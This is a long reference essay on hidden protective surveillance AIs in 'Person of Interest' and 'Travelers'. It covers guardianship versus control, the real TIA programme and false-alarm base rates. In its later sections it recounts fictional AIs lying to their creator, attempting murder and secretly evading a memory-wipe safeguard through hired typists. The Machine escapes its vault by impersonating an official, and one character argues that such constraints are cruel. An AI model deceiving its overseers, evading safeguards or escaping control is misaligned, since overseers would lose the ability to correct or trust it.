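# Hidden protective surveillance AI in television and film: Person of Interest, Travelers and related works

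## What a hidden guardian AI is, and the works that portray one

*Person of Interest* is an American television series about a computer that secretly watches everyone and a handful of people who use what it finds to prevent murders. Jonathan Nolan created it, and CBS broadcast its 103 episodes in five seasons between 22 September 2011 and 21 June 2016. In the first-season version of the opening voice-over, which IMDb reproduces in full, the programmer Harold Finch tells the viewer "You are being watched" and says the government has a secret machine. He built it to detect acts of terror, but "it sees everything", including violent crimes among ordinary people. The government considered those crimes "irrelevant" and would not act on them, so Finch found a partner with the skills to intervene. The two men work in secret while the authorities hunt them, and Finch says they will find anyone whose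 "number's up", whether victim or perpetrator.

Inside the story, the people Finch is addressing will never hear him. They don't know that the machine exists, and someone whose life it saves sees at most a stranger in a suit who turned up at the right moment. A hidden guardian, as the term is used here, is an AI that protects people who don't know that it exists or that it is acting on them. The AI still counts as hidden if a person has read about it in the newspaper but doesn't know that it helped cause her to miss a train.

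*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, three of which help to define a hidden guardian. In Protector God, a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI makes people as happy as it can, intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control over their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. This AI is a hidden guardian, though a far grander one than Finch's. In Benevolent Dictator, the AI also looks after people, but everybody knows that it runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. Because its rule is open, people can at least argue about it. In the third scenario, *1984*, humans run a surveillance state.

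State surveillance can be as secret as a hidden guardian, but it differs in who does the judging. In ordinary surveillance, officials choose the targets and read the results, and a legislature can cut off funding to the institutions they work for. For example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 to track potential terrorists, and Congress cut off its funds in 2003 after public concern about mass surveillance grew. *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction* (Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez, 2016) adds that some of the office's work apparently continued under other names, as the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. Nolan based much of the fictional machine on the office's main programme, Total Information Awareness, as he explained in October 2013 in Smithsonian magazine's *How TV’s “Person of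 Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*.

Finch's system is an instrument of the state when it looks for terrorists and a hidden guardian when it looks for ordinary murders. At first, the state doesn't know that anyone is using the system's output about ordinary murders.

### The story of *Person of Interest*

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Finch, a reclusive billionaire, builds the Machine for the US government. It uses phone calls, emails and camera feeds to identify people planning terrorist attacks. It also detects plans for ordinary murders, so Finch teaches it to sort threats into a "relevant" list of terrorist threats, which goes to the government, and an "irrelevant" list of the rest, which the Machine erases every night. After officials guarding the secret have his friend and business partner, Nathan Ingram, killed in a bombing, Finch decides to act on the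 irrelevant list himself. A back door into the system gives him only the social security number of someone involved in a coming killing. He hires John Reese, a former soldier and CIA operative whom the government believes dead, to find out the rest and intervene. Two New York detectives, Joss Carter and Lionel Fusco, end up helping. So do Sameen Shaw, a government assassin whose employers turned on her, and Root, a hacker who becomes the Machine's "analog interface", the human through whom it speaks and acts.

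In the third season a second AI, Samaritan, comes online. It began as a government project that Congress cancelled, and a private intelligence company, Decima Technologies, now runs it without the limits that Finch gave the Machine. Samaritan begins reshaping society, and Finch's group spends the fourth season hiding from it. In the fifth, Finch releases a computer virus that will destroy Samaritan, along with the Machine and much of the world's computing. Samaritan sends a last copy of itself to a satellite, and Reese dies on a rooftop so that a copy of the Machine can follow and destroy it. Finch survives and returns to his fiancée, who had thought him dead. The Machine later returns to Earth and contacts Shaw to continue the group's work.

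At first, *Person of Interest* was not obviously a story about AI. Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television*, published the week of the finale, describes the first season as a crime-fighting show with a nifty plot device. Each week brought a number and a rescue. Most of the numbers belonged to people in danger. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez count 16 victims and 7 aggressors in the first season, and 20 victims and one perpetrator in the third. Samaritan doesn't arrive until about halfway through the series, after viewers have seen the Machine save many lives and have good reason to be on its side.

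Nolan had already written about mass surveillance in *The Dark Knight* (2008), which he co-wrote and in which Batman turns Gotham's mobile phones into a device for finding the Joker. Greg Plageman ran *Person of Interest* with him, and J. J. Abrams was among the executive producers. The show drew a large audience for such odd material, averaging 14.3 million viewers in its first season, but the average had fallen to 6.1 million by the fifth, which CBS cut to 13 episodes.

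### The story of *Travelers*

*Travelers*, created by Brad Wright, ran for 34 episodes over three seasons between October 2016 and December 2018, first on the Canadian channel Showcase and Netflix, then on Netflix alone. Its AI, the Director, exists in a ruined future and tries to prevent that future by sending human minds back to the present. Each mind takes over a present-day person, the host, at the recorded moment of that person's death, then keeps up the host's life as cover. The host's family and colleagues don't know that the person they knew is gone. Teams of five carry out the Director's missions, which are meant to prevent a chain of catastrophes.

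### Guardianship and control

Both AIs have protective jobs, but that doesn't settle what they do to the people they protect. Suppose a tenant leaves a spare key with a neighbour. While the tenant is at work, the neighbour smells gas, lets herself in, turns off the stove and never mentions it. The tenant's evening goes as she had planned. A month later, the neighbour uses the key again, finds a letter offering the tenant a job in another city, and throws it away because she is sure the move would end in misery. The neighbour may be right, but the tenant now stays in a town she might have left and thinks that staying was her own idea.

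Guardianship prevents a specific harm and leaves people's aims alone, as in turning off the gas. Throwing away the letter is control, because it chooses or replaces people's aims and options.

The distinction is unclear in some cases. If the neighbour gets rid of the tenant's cigarettes, she both prevents a harm and overrides an aim, and reasonable people will disagree about how to classify that. Anyone who stops a murder also interferes with the murderer's aims. A guardian has to block an aim to hurt somebody else, but doesn't go on to decide how the would-be killer should spend the rest of his life.

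The bigger difficulty is that the tenant sees nothing in either case. Nolan made a similar point about privacy to Smithsonian magazine, arguing that people who lose their right to speak or to assemble know about it, while people who lose their privacy may not find out until it is far too late. In the same interview he granted that the series assumes a potentially controversial idea, that "in the right hands, such a device could be a good thing." The two remarks are compatible, because a neighbour may deserve the key even though the tenant has no way to check. Tegmark's Protector God also looks less gentle by this comparison, since in Conn's summary it preserves a *feeling* of control, which the tenant who never saw the letter also has.

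The title narration of *Person of Interest* eventually includes the slide from protection to control. From the third episode of the last season, according to Person of Interest Wiki, lines by John Greer, the head of Decima, interrupt Finch's warning about a secret government system. Greer calls it "a system you asked for, to keep you safe", and says the public has given it the power to "index, order and control the lives of ordinary people". His claim of consent is partly true. In the first episode, whose script appears in Person of Interest Wiki's *Pilot*, Finch tells Reese that the public wanted protection but "just didn't want to know how" it worked, so the government kept the system secret. People had asked for safety in a general way, but they could not have asked for an AI they had never heard of.

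A Gizmodo essay describes the two AIs as fighting over a very fine line between benevolent and oppressive surveillance, and it draws that line by their goals. The Machine gives out people's information only to save them, while Samaritan's goal is order. This distinction seems right but incomplete, because goals are hard to inspect from outside, especially in a secret system, and Greer would describe Samaritan's goal as keeping people safe. It helps to look also at how each system is set up.

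### Five questions to put to any such system

The following questions are original to this reference and don't come from a scholarly theory. They are useful mainly because a viewer can answer them from what happens on screen, without trusting anyone's account of what an AI is for.

1. What harms may it act on?
2. How much does it reveal, and to whom?
3. Who carries out its decisions?
4. Who can object?
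5. Who can stop it?

None of them addresses whether the system's predictions are correct. In the first episode of *Person of Interest*, Finch assures Reese that his information is "incomplete, but it's never wrong", and the plots tend to bear him out, except for a period in the last season when the Machine is damaged. Real forecasters can't offer that assurance, but assuming it in fiction makes it easier to discuss what an AI should be allowed to do with correct predictions without also arguing about whether it has any.

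Limiting the range of harms that an AI is meant to prevent probably does the most to keep guardianship from turning into control. "Planned killings" is a narrow category, and an observer can usually tell whether a case belongs in it. Finch narrows it further when he explains that he means crimes planned days or weeks ahead, not those committed in the heat of the moment. "Disorder" is much broader, because nearly anything a person does might contribute to it. The Director's remit, preventing catastrophe, is also broader than it sounds, because almost any event can turn out to contribute to a catastrophe, and an AI with the historical record could find a reason to interfere nearly anywhere.

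Revealing more to users is not always better, because users who can see everything a surveillance system sees can use it to blackmail people. But users who see very little have to find out the rest themselves. Reese does this by breaking into homes and listening in on phones, so his work is intrusive even though the AI reveals little. The people being protected usually learn nothing, however much the users are told.

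The Machine and the Director both depend heavily on human agents, who can hesitate, ask for a reason or refuse. This limits the AIs' power somewhat. How much it does so depends on whether the agents know enough of a plan to judge it, rather than just one small step, and on what happens to them if they refuse.

The power to object to a system and the power to stop it can belong to different people. To object is to contest a particular decision and have somebody listen. A person who doesn't know about a hidden guardian cannot do this, so she depends on somebody else being able to do it for her. The police in *Minority Report* (2002), who arrest people for murders they have not yet committed, at least operate in public view. To stop a system is to switch it off or take away its means of acting, which someone can do without having heard any complaints. In *Person of Interest*, Finch tells Reese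 that while he was building the Machine he thought "an off switch would come in handy". The switch protects the public from the Machine but not from Finch. In *Travelers*, the people of the present mostly have nobody in Finch's position. For much of the series they could not switch the Director off even if they knew all about it, because its hardware will only be built in the future.

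## How the Machine turns surveillance into a single number

The Machine takes in the movements and conversations of a whole country and gives Finch a nine-digit number. Viewers glimpse the steps in between only when the picture switches to the Machine's view. In the first episode, one of these shots shows Finch and Reese walking through Central Park. A yellow square marks the two men, and captions transcribe the conversations around them. A woman nearby is talking to her partner about moving in, and the Machine marks their conversation as irrelevant to its investigation, according to the transcript in Person of Interest Wiki's *Episode 1x01 “Pilot”*.

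### From feeds to a suspicion

Nearly all of the Machine's data comes from systems that other people built for other purposes. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine* lists camera footage, phone calls, GPS positions, electronic payments, emails and social media. The Machine also draws on the databases of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, and of foreign bodies such as Interpol. It first has to identify the people in this data. Modules shown on its start-up screen recognise people by face, voice and gait, so a figure on a subway camera and a voice on a phone line can go into the same file.

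Working out what a person intends is harder. The entertainment site Screen Rant gives the example of the word "kill", which people often say on the phone without planning to kill anyone. The Machine therefore checks the voice for stress and examines web searches, purchases, criminal records and contacts. No single item proves much. A man who says he'll kill his brother-in-law is probably just annoyed, but the threat is more worrying if he has also bought a gun and looked up when the brother-in-law finishes work. Finch limits himself to planned killings because a killing in a sudden rage leaves hardly any records beforehand.

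The series is vague about how the Machine weighs all this, but it shows the assessment changing. The science fiction writer Peter Watts (2015), in an essay also titled *Person of Interest*, points out a small status window where the threat level changes after the Machine overhears new dialogue. One of the start-up modules is called "Bayesian networks", a real type of statistical model that updates the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in.

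In the third-season episode "Nothing to Hide", the screen shows the Machine analysing a man named Wayne Kruger under two headings, victim and perpetrator. The victim column includes "locatability", "mobility" and "defensibility", which seem to mean how easily an attacker could find him, whether he could get away and whether he could fight back. The perpetrator column includes "motivation", "capability" and "acquisition", presumably of a weapon. So the Machine judges which role a person will play, but it doesn't tell Finch.

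### Relevant and irrelevant

When the Machine predicts a killing, it decides whom to tell. Finch tells Reese that "relevant" events would cause massive loss of life. According to Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine inserts a social security number for these events into an NSA or FBI report without identifying the source. Most officials assume that another intelligence agency supplied the number, and some call the source "Research". The Machine puts all other events on the irrelevant list.

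The line between relevant and irrelevant numbers does not depend on how wicked a murder is, and it is harder to draw than Finch suggests. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez give the example of Fermín Ordóñez, a Cuban-American taxi driver in the second season whose case looks like ordinary street crime. He turns out to be working with Estonian gangsters who trade in information about international terrorism. Sameen Shaw, who used to kill people on the relevant list, becomes an irrelevant number when her employers turn on her. The Machine also classifies Nathan Ingram, Finch's business partner, as irrelevant even though the bombing that kills him causes mass casualties, which is hard to reconcile with the rule Finch gives Reese.

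Officials who receive a relevant number can also misread it. In the third-season episode "4C", the Machine gives the government the number of a man named Owen Matthews because it has predicted that an assassin will crash a plane full of people to kill him. The agency that handles relevant numbers thinks the danger is the national embarrassment he would cause by testifying, so the Machine has to put Reese on the flight.

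### What nine digits leave out

Irrelevant numbers reach Finch by payphone. The Machine reads out a code made of book titles and authors' initials. Finch looks up the books' Dewey Decimal numbers, which libraries use for shelving, and combines them into a social security number. Watts says that Finch bought up the city's obsolete payphones to keep them in service. In rare cases the Machine sends a different identifier, such as an immigrant's registration number.

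In the first episode, Finch says he gets so little information because his access has to stay secret, and he would lose it if anyone noticed. Watts at first found the device silly and wondered why the Machine couldn't give a few more details, but cites a reason that the series supplies later. Finch doesn't trust anyone, including himself, to spy on everybody, so he built a closed system that points to a danger without exposing details that corrupt people could use.

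Neither reason quite explains why the Machine leaves out the person's role. An extra letter, V for victim or P for perpetrator, would be about as easy to hide as the nine digits, and a blackmailer could do little with it. A better reason is that Reese would probably treat a P as a verdict on someone who had not yet done anything. With only a number, he has to investigate before he acts.

That restraint can lead Finch and Reese to misread a correct number, as the first episode shows with Diane Hansen, a prosecutor whose number is the first one Finch gives Reese. They know only who she is. Because she puts criminals in prison, they look for people with a grudge against her, and settle on a colleague she used to date and a defendant named Lawrence Pope. When they learn that corrupt police officers framed Pope, they conclude that she is in danger for having found out. Reese is waiting to save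 her when she greets the officers as their boss. By then, somebody has stabbed Pope to death in his cell on her orders, while Finch and Reese, who might have prevented it, were busy protecting her.

The missing letter also leads Reese to invade the privacy of innocent people. If he knew that someone was a likely victim, he could sometimes ask her who might want her dead. Since he doesn't know, he begins by searching her home and turning her phone into a microphone, as he would with a killer.

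Because of this ambiguity, viewers and characters have to work out together in each episode whether the person is a victim or a perpetrator. Sometimes the answer is both, as when a husband and wife in the second season have each paid to have the other killed. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez think the ambiguity also feeds paranoia, because anyone on screen may turn out to be an aggressor. They connect it with the "Universal Adversary", an official American term for an enemy defined so loosely that it could be almost anybody.

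This describes the feel of an episode more accurately than the cases themselves, at least later in the series. By the same counts, always guessing "victim" would be right about 70% of the time in the first season (16 of 23 cases) and 95% of the time in the third (20 of 21). A viewer who remembers earlier cases has little reason to suspect the person of the week, and neither does Reese. Chicago police also combined the two roles, in a risk list that covered both likely victims of shootings and likely shooters.

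### The real programme behind the Machine

Total Information Awareness (TIA), the Pentagon programme that Nolan used as a model, started from the same premise as the Machine. Its head, the retired admiral John Poindexter, argued in an August 2002 speech that terrorists have to engage in transactions and "will leave signatures in this information space". The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) quotes the speech and explains the method. Computers would search records in bulk, including visa applications, car rentals and purchases of airline tickets and chemicals, for patterns that might point to an attack. Investigators would identify the people involved only after the search had found such a pattern.

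The planners had in mind the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who had taken flying lessons without caring about take-off or landing, bought one-way tickets late and in cash, and received deposits from abroad. Together, these acts could look alarming even if each one was legal.

Some of the companion projects resemble items on the Machine's start-up screen. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes software to find links between people, places and events in news reports and intelligence messages. The agency also wanted to recognise people at a distance by their faces and movements, even in disguise, and to pick out suspicious behaviour on video. DARPA assured Congress that its tests used only artificial data or legally obtained foreign intelligence. It had also changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the programme's name, because the old name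 suggested dossiers on American citizens.

TIA's planners also worried about how much to show analysts, but their solution was almost the reverse of Finch's. Salon's *Total Information Awareness* (2003) describes a study DARPA commissioned that recommended "selective revelation". An analyst might ask whether anyone had recently bought unusual amounts of certain chemicals and rented a large truck. The computer would answer only yes or no, and the analyst would need permission from a judge or similar authority to learn the name. Teresa Lunt, a computer scientist at the Palo Alto Research Center, was to build a "privacy appliance", a separate box that would hide names and social security numbers from analysts without the right clearance.

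So an analyst using TIA would have seen the suspicious behaviour without knowing who was behind it, whereas Finch gets only an identity. A judge could have weighed the chemicals and the truck before anyone learned whose they were. Finch has no evidence to show a judge, since the number comes without reasons. Lunt conceded, however, that her approach might hide so much that analysts couldn't see how people were connected.

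Work on the privacy appliance stopped when Congress cut off TIA's funds, so nobody found out how well it would have worked. "TIA lives on", a 2006 article by the journalist Shane Harris, reported that much of the other research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the NSA. According to the National Research Council's summary of his findings, key projects were renamed but kept their funding, often under the same contracts. Congress had meant to rein in mass surveillance, but one immediate effect was to remove it from public view while stopping research into protecting privacy.

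Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that the writers consulted Harris "again and again". Nolan thought that storage, a subject of Harris's book on surveillance, might be the most profound issue, because an archive gathered under a president people trust will still exist under one they don't. The Machine's midnight erasure of the irrelevant list makes sense as a response to that worry. In the first episode, though, Finch describes the erasure mainly as his mistake, because every night it deleted the names of people he might have saved.

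### What Gmail and PRISM have in common with it

Nolan also compared the Machine to Gmail. He wanted a system that nobody could use against political rivals, and the simplest answer seemed to be a black box that takes in all the information and produces only the right answers. He said in 2013 that Gmail worked in exactly that way. People accepted it because Google promised that no human would read their emails, only a machine that would then show them advertisements.

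The comparison with Gmail explains why the Machine's data collection might seem tolerable, but the two systems' outputs have very different consequences. A badly chosen advertisement does its recipient no harm, whereas the Machine's output leads a former CIA operative to break into somebody's home, copy her email and read it himself. Unlike the people the Machine watches, Gmail's users had also signed up for an account.

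The series had been on the air for almost two years when Edward Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013. The disclosures revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and other data from American internet companies, including Google and Facebook. Its official targets were foreigners abroad, but it also collected messages that Americans exchanged with them. Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that he reacted with "a mixture of jubilation and horror". He added that careful newspaper readers already knew most of it, because the former NSA official William Binney had been talking about it publicly for years.

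PRISM confirmed that, as in the story, a secret government system was drawing on the services people used every day. Reese's habit of listening through other people's phones also had a factual basis. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez cite an account by Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who published Snowden's documents, of a meeting at which reporters knew that the government could remotely turn phones and laptops into bugs. But PRISM did not show that any computer could combine such material and tell who was about to commit murder. Nolan regarded that ability as the fictional part. He said that deducing people's motives would take a machine at least as smart as a human being, and in 2013 he thought that was a long way off.

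That gap has narrowed now that AI models can read a stranger's messages and plausibly describe what the writer wants. But to do the Machine's job, a system would have to be right about millions of strangers every day, almost none of whom will be involved in a killing.

### The false alarms that never arrive

Finch tells Reese that someone is murdered in New York every 18 hours, which is about 1.33 killings a day. The city had roughly 8.2 million residents when the series began. Suppose a detector raises one correct alarm for every killing and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the population each day. It would raise 8,200 false alarms and 1.33 true ones a day, so only about one alarm in 6,150 would be right.

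When an event has a low base rate, meaning it is rare in the whole population, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones, because nearly everyone being checked is innocent. A more accurate detector helps, but it has to be extraordinarily accurate to overcome this.

| Share of people wrongly flagged each day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|
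| 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 8,200 | 0.016% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8.2 | 14% |
| 1 in 6.15 million | 1.33 | 50% |

For just half of its alarms to be right, then, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in six million a day. Even that limit is too high, because it counts every murder and Finch is interested only in planned ones. If half the murders were planned, the detector could make only half as many mistakes.

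Combining tests would reduce the Machine's false alarms, but less so when the tests wrongly flag the same people. The Machine might flag people by their phone calls and then check their purchases. If each test wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, and their errors were independent, the two together would wrongly flag only one in a million. Often the errors won't be independent. A crime novelist researching poisons will have alarming searches and alarming purchases for the same innocent reason.

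TIA faced a harder version of the problem, since terrorists planning an attack are much rarer than murderers. DARPA wanted its patterns to cover at least 90% of known foreign terrorist attacks, but that target did not measure how many innocent people would also match them. DARPA accepted that it would have to demonstrate the tools' accuracy before anyone deployed them. Barbara Simons, a computer scientist who attended the privacy study's meetings, told Salon that when she heard Poindexter talk about catching terrorists before they strike, she "just didn't think that was possible".

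*Person of Interest* avoids this problem by making the Machine almost always right. Reese's break-ins are easier to forgive when every home he enters belongs to someone who is about to be involved in a violent crime. With the 0.1% detector, he would have to investigate about 6,150 people for each killing he prevented, and nearly all of them would have no connection to any murder. The question of whether he may search a victim's bedroom to save her life would rarely arise, because few of the people he investigated would be victims.

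When the Machine fails, it usually sends numbers late or not at all. In the second season, a virus delays the numbers, and several people die. Later the Machine sends none for ten days, and planned murders in the city rise. False alarms are the focus of an episode only in the fifth season, in "SNAFU", when the team restarts the damaged Machine and it produces 30 numbers at once. Reese traces a bomb threat to a student who wants a day off school, and Fusco pursues a suspected killer who is an actor in a play. The Machine can still detect violent words and actions, but it has lost the context it needs to judge which ones are serious. The team scatters across the city to check the 30 numbers, and one of the people they dismiss as harmless is a former convict whom Samaritan's side recruits at the end of the episode.

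## The limits Finch builds into the Machine

Finch limits the Machine because earlier versions lied to him, and at least one tried to kill him. In the fourth-season episode "Prophets", he says he went through 43 versions and all but one tried to trick or kill him. He could control even that one only "by crippling it". In the speech, quoted in TV Tropes' *Prophets*, he says he put it "in chains, bereft of voice or memory".

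Flashbacks to late 2001 show three of the failures. On 13 October, Finch gives the earliest version a survival problem, and it answers that Bob should leave Alice behind. Troubled by this, he checks its code and finds lines he didn't write. The program tells him that he added them. On 29 November, another version locks out his partner, Nathan Ingram, starts hacking into Ingram's computer and ignores Finch's commands until he pulls the plug. On 31 December, after Finch refuses to let a version out, it overheats a server to start a fire, so that the fire-suppression system will release halon and suffocate him. He puts out the fire and takes a hammer to the computer.

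Finch had 42 failed versions of the Machine in 79 days, about one every two days. Abigail Nussbaum writes in *This Is the Next World*, her PopMatters essay on the series, that they turned on him within hours of coming online.

The lies probably did more than the fire to shape what Finch built next. Although he could stop the fire with a hammer, he couldn't check a program's honesty by asking it questions, so he needed limits that would work even if the program lied. He also put limits on the version he started on 1 January 2002, which he managed to teach to care about people.

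### A number and nothing more

Giving out only a number prevents everyone, including Finch, from browsing through other people's lives, but it also leads to mistakes like the one about Diane Hansen. The limit does little to protect the person whose number comes up. In the second-season episode "Relevance", Shaw kills people for the government because a source she knows as "Research" has identified them, and she doesn't need to read their emails to do it.

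Ingram got around the limit to try to save the people on the irrelevant list. Before the Machine went to the government in 2009, he added a back door that let him see the list, without telling Finch. According to The A.V. Club's review of the *Person of Interest* episode "Zero Day", he had saved five people and failed to save seven by the time Finch found out in September 2010. Finch told him that people had been dying for a long time and cut off his access. Ingram's own number came up at about the same moment. The limit worked as Finch intended and hid the number from both men, although Finch would have broken the limit to save Ingram. Government agents killed Ingram 13 days later.

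Finch also left a way into the Machine so that someone could repair it after a catastrophic crash. When it crashes, the Machine calls a payphone in the New York Public Library and gives whoever answers full access for 24 hours, which Root calls "God Mode". The reviewer sunbunny, who covered *Person of Interest* for Doux Reviews, called this a stupid plan. It relied on nobody finding out about the phone and on Finch getting there in time, and Finch hadn't told Reese about it so that Reese could use it if Finch died. Decima finds out about the phone and attacks the Machine with a virus to cause the crash.

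Finch diverts the call to two phones, and Root and Reese each answer one. The season finale, also called "God Mode", shows what people might do with an open system. In a park, Root asks the Machine to find glasses for Finch, who has lost his. It directs her to a stranger with the same prescription, and she steals the glasses from his backpack. She then tracks down Lawrence Szilard, the engineer who reassembled the Machine for the government, and hints that his daughter, who is in hiding, will be in danger unless he helps.

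Full access leads to a theft and a threat within a day, much as Finch feared. Reese has the same access, and he keeps interrupting his search for Finch to save people. The people he saves include a prisoner in a storage unit and a couple at their wedding, according to a scene-by-scene account of the *Person of Interest* finale on the discussion site MetaFilter.

### Code that nobody can change

Finch also tried to prevent anyone from altering the Machine after he handed it over. A government that could rewrite the Machine's definition of a threat could aim it at protesters or political rivals, and so could a remote hacker. According to Person of Interest Wiki, the episode "Bad Code" establishes that changing the code requires physical access to the hardware. That would have been weak protection against the government, which had the hardware in its own vault. In "God Mode" Finch describes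 a stricter limit, saying that the Machine accepts changes to its programming only when someone attacks it.

Because Finch sealed the Machine's code against people, nobody can correct its mistakes or his, and the Machine is left to update, repair and patch itself. This is a strange result, since Finch had once found that a program contained lines he hadn't written.

The series isn't consistent about the seal. Finch cuts off Ingram's access to the numbers in 2010 by writing a quick script in the library, even though the Machine has been in government hands for more than a year. Perhaps Ingram's back door let Finch change who received the numbers but nothing deeper.

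### Messages by payphone

The coded calls about books make the Machine's messages useless to an eavesdropper. They also severely limit its ability to lie, because an AI that can send only a number can't flatter Finch, bargain with him or tell him that he wrote its code. This second purpose is an inference, but it fits his remark about leaving the Machine without a voice.

The limit makes it harder for the Machine to communicate anything unusual. After Root kidnaps Finch at the end of the first season, Reese looks into a street camera and demands help. A payphone rings, and he hears a string of words such as "uncertainty", "romeo" and "zulu", each in a different person's voice. He needs to find his friend quickly but has to work out the code first. Watts, who disliked much of the early *Person of Interest*, says the call was the moment that hooked him.

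By "Zero Day" the Machine itself is in danger, but it can communicate only by identifying people. It sends Finch the social security number of Ernest Thornhill, a company head who turns out not to exist. Thornhill is the Machine's own alias, and sending his number is its way of asking for help.

The Machine has also been buying payphone companies under the Thornhill alias. Watts credits Finch with the purchases, but in "Zero Day" the buyer is Thornhill. Readers of Doux Reviews suggested that the Machine was keeping the phones in service because it could not deliver numbers without them. If so, Finch had restricted the Machine to an obsolete technology, which it then bought so that it could keep using it.

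After the crash, the Machine can speak, still in a patchwork of other people's recorded voices. It also communicates in other ways when speech would give it away. In the third-season episode "Aletheia", while government agents torture Root, the Machine beeps Morse code to her from a nearby phone. Watts notes that the pitch is too high for her middle-aged captors to hear.

### Deleting its memory every midnight

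Finch added the nightly deletion in 2006, four years after the surviving version first ran. He says the Machine had "imprinted" on him, as a child does on a parent. It had altered its own code to look out for him and arranged for him to meet Grace, the woman he later asked to marry him. None of this hurt anyone, but an AI that watches everybody and favors one man might eventually protect him at somebody else's expense. According to the summary on Person of Interest Wiki, Finch thought the world needed a machine, not a person, to protect it.

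The Machine deletes its memory every midnight and restores itself 1.618 seconds later with only its core code and the relevant numbers. Ingram thought this was cruel, because "memories make us who we are". Finch replied that letting the Machine evolve beyond what he had programmed was an existential risk.

A fifth-season flashback shows the first deletion. The Machine discovers the code while Finch is writing it and pleads with him not to use it, but he does. Just after midnight he begs the Machine to say something, and it says hello and asks whether he is its administrator.

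A reader of Doux Reviews asked how the Machine could tell a relevant threat from an irrelevant one with only a day's data. The raw records probably stay in other organisations' databases, where the Machine can search them again each morning, but it loses its own conclusions and anything it has learned about Finch from knowing him.

### How Thornhill's staff put the memory back

In November 2012 "Ernest Thornhill" opened a bank account with one penny, and within 24 hours it held $20 million. The Machine probably had to work that quickly because it would forget the scheme at midnight unless it had already arranged for somebody to remind it.

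The money paid for the Thornhill Corporation, a data-entry company. The Machine hired staff online, and none of them knew what their work was for. Before midnight each night, it printed out its memories in encrypted form. At midnight Finch's code deleted the originals. The next day the staff typed the printed characters back in, which restored the Machine's memories.

Root forces Finch to cooperate by threatening Grace, and they discover the scheme together. They walk into an office full of printouts, which Root compares to an external hard drive. When Finch explains the deletion, she is horrified and tells him, "You killed it every night." Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* treats the scene as the discovery of a crime.

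The typists could not have restored much. Another reader of Doux Reviews worked out that retyping one terabyte in a day would take about two million people, each hitting 300 keys a minute around the clock. A more plausible office of 100 typists, working eight hours at that speed, would enter 14.4 million characters, or about 14 megabytes. That is far too little for a country's phone calls, but enough for more than two million words of notes. Several readers compared the printouts to the notes that the hero of the film *Memento* writes to himself because he can't form new memories. The comparison seems right, since the Machine could keep a short account of what it was, what it had learned and what to do next.

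Finch's code deleted the memories inside the Machine as intended, but the Machine had put a copy outside, where the code couldn't reach. To prevent this, Finch would also have had to keep the Machine from earning money and giving people instructions. The people who typed the memories back in had no way to know they were undoing a safeguard that existed partly for their benefit.

### The empty vault

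In "God Mode", Reese and Shaw are looking for Finch, whom Root has taken with her to find the Machine. The Machine can't reveal its location, apparently because Finch programmed it not to, but it can still give clues. It sends Reese back to the library with a book code. A safe behind the shelf contains a map of three nuclear sites where Finch and Ingram thought the government might have put the Machine.

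Root and Finch reach the right site first. According to Houston Press, it is at Hanford in Washington state, and Finch had hoped to find the Machine gone. The vault contains a caretaker at a table and some leftover wires. Finch tells Root, "You said you wanted to set The Machine free. I already did" (quoted in TV Tropes' *God Mode*). She is about to shoot him when Shaw shoots her in the shoulder.

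Finch explains that he realised too late that he had given the Machine to the wrong people. He expected somebody to try to take it over eventually but didn't know who, so he circulated code for a virus for any attacker to build on, and hid a second virus inside it. The Machine accepted changes when under attack, so Decima's assault delivered the hidden code, which allowed the Machine to protect itself.

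People died as a result of the plan while Decima's virus was delaying the numbers. Finch also apologises to Reese for the death of Jessica, the woman Reese had loved, and traces her death to his own decision to distribute the virus. He admits he knew somebody might get hurt.

The Machine had itself moved by impersonating Special Counsel, the official who runs the programme, over the phone. The caretaker who moved it says he was acting on Special Counsel's orders. The Machine also faked emails and transport requests, according to Gizmodo's *The best hour of science fiction television I’ve watched in forever*. Workers shipped it out one node at a time so that it never stopped running.

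According to Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine's move took five weeks. Since Root and Finch reach the vault only about a day after the crash, the Machine must have begun moving well before the crash. It also needed more than a day's memory to carry out a five-week plan, so the typists at Thornhill may have made the escape possible.

Special Counsel asks Finch to get the Machine back or build another one, and offers him anything he wants. Finch answers that the Machine now controls itself and will send numbers if it wants to. It sends none for several days. Then a payphone rings near Finch and Reese, and the government receives a number too. The Machine also calls Root, who is now in a psychiatric hospital.

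### Root's complaint and Finch's answer

Root argues against the limits in "Bad Code", early in the second season. She says that anything capable of understanding human behaviour "has to be at least as smart as a human", so Finch must have created a life. She says he then "ripped out its voice, locked it in a cage" and handed it to corrupt people. Finch replies that he made a machine, a system and nothing else.

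Her argument has a gap, because an AI might be clever enough to predict people without being able to suffer, and most of what is wrong with caging something depends on whether it can suffer. But Finch's behaviour supports her argument. He deleted the Machine's memories because it was becoming attached to him, which is hard to reconcile with calling it only a system. By "Zero Day" he concedes that the truth is "somewhere in the middle". Arthur Claypool, the programmer who designed Samaritan, goes further in "Aletheia". When Finch objects to his talking about the Machine as a child, Claypool calls this "a false dichotomy" because "It's all electricity", according to The A.V. Club.

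Critics have mostly taken Root's side on this point. Nussbaum writes in PopMatters that Finch commits terrible abuses against a being the series presents as alive and able to suffer. According to the blog Mark Watches, Finch basically killed the Machine every day.

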